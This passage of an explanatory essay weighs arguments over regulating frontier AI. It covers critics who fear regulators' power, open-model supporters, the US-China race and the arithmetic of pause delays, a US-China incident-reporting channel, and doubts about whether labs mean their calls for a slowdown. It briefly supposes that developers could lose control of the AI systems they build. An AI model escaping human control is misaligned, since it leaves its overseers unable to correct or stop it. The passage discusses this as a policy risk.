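Some critics think the proposed controls are more dangerous than the risks they are meant to reduce. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, called Amodei's second essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would also let those companies shut out newcomers.

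Both objections have some merit. Aviation regulators make mistakes too, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX. A government that could stop any AI model might use that power against its critics. But leaving the decision to developers also concentrates power, and voters cannot remove the companies that would hold it. Abuse would be less likely if courts could review decisions, reasons were published, and the law narrowly defined what the regulator could stop. Newcomers would have less to fear if the rules applied only to the most capable models, which small companies can rarely afford to train.

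Some supporters of open models, which anyone can download and run, also suspect that the leading laboratories want rules to protect them from competitors. They also make the practical point that outside researchers can study an open model without waiting for an invitation. Zuckerberg argued in August for lower American barriers to such models. However, nobody can take a model out of use once thousands of people have copies of it, so any decision to hold back an open model has to come before its release. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities of its July agents soon. If they do, people will need better defences against such agents whatever the leading companies decide.

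The Trump administration has supported voluntary measures but not a compulsory slowdown. In September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the country would not be "putting on brakes". The usual argument is that a pause in the United States would let China catch up. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so Anthropic's six-week delay used up roughly an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. If a 90-day wait delayed each generation by the full 90 days, two generations would be enough to lose a six-month lead.

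This is a good argument against waiting alone for long, and a reason to seek an agreement. It is a weaker argument for speed, because a country doesn't benefit from winning the race if it then loses control of what it has built. The two governments took a small step in September by agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel could help each side learn from the other's accidents, but it doesn't commit either to slowing down.

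Others doubt that the companies mean what they say. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wishes there were someone who could do something about Altman's concern. The Tribune cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. Altman answers that caution has a "real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes its safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. That explains why a company might want common rules but still not stop by itself. If control turns out to be harder than the companies expect, the decision to wait will therefore depend on rules that do not yet exist.
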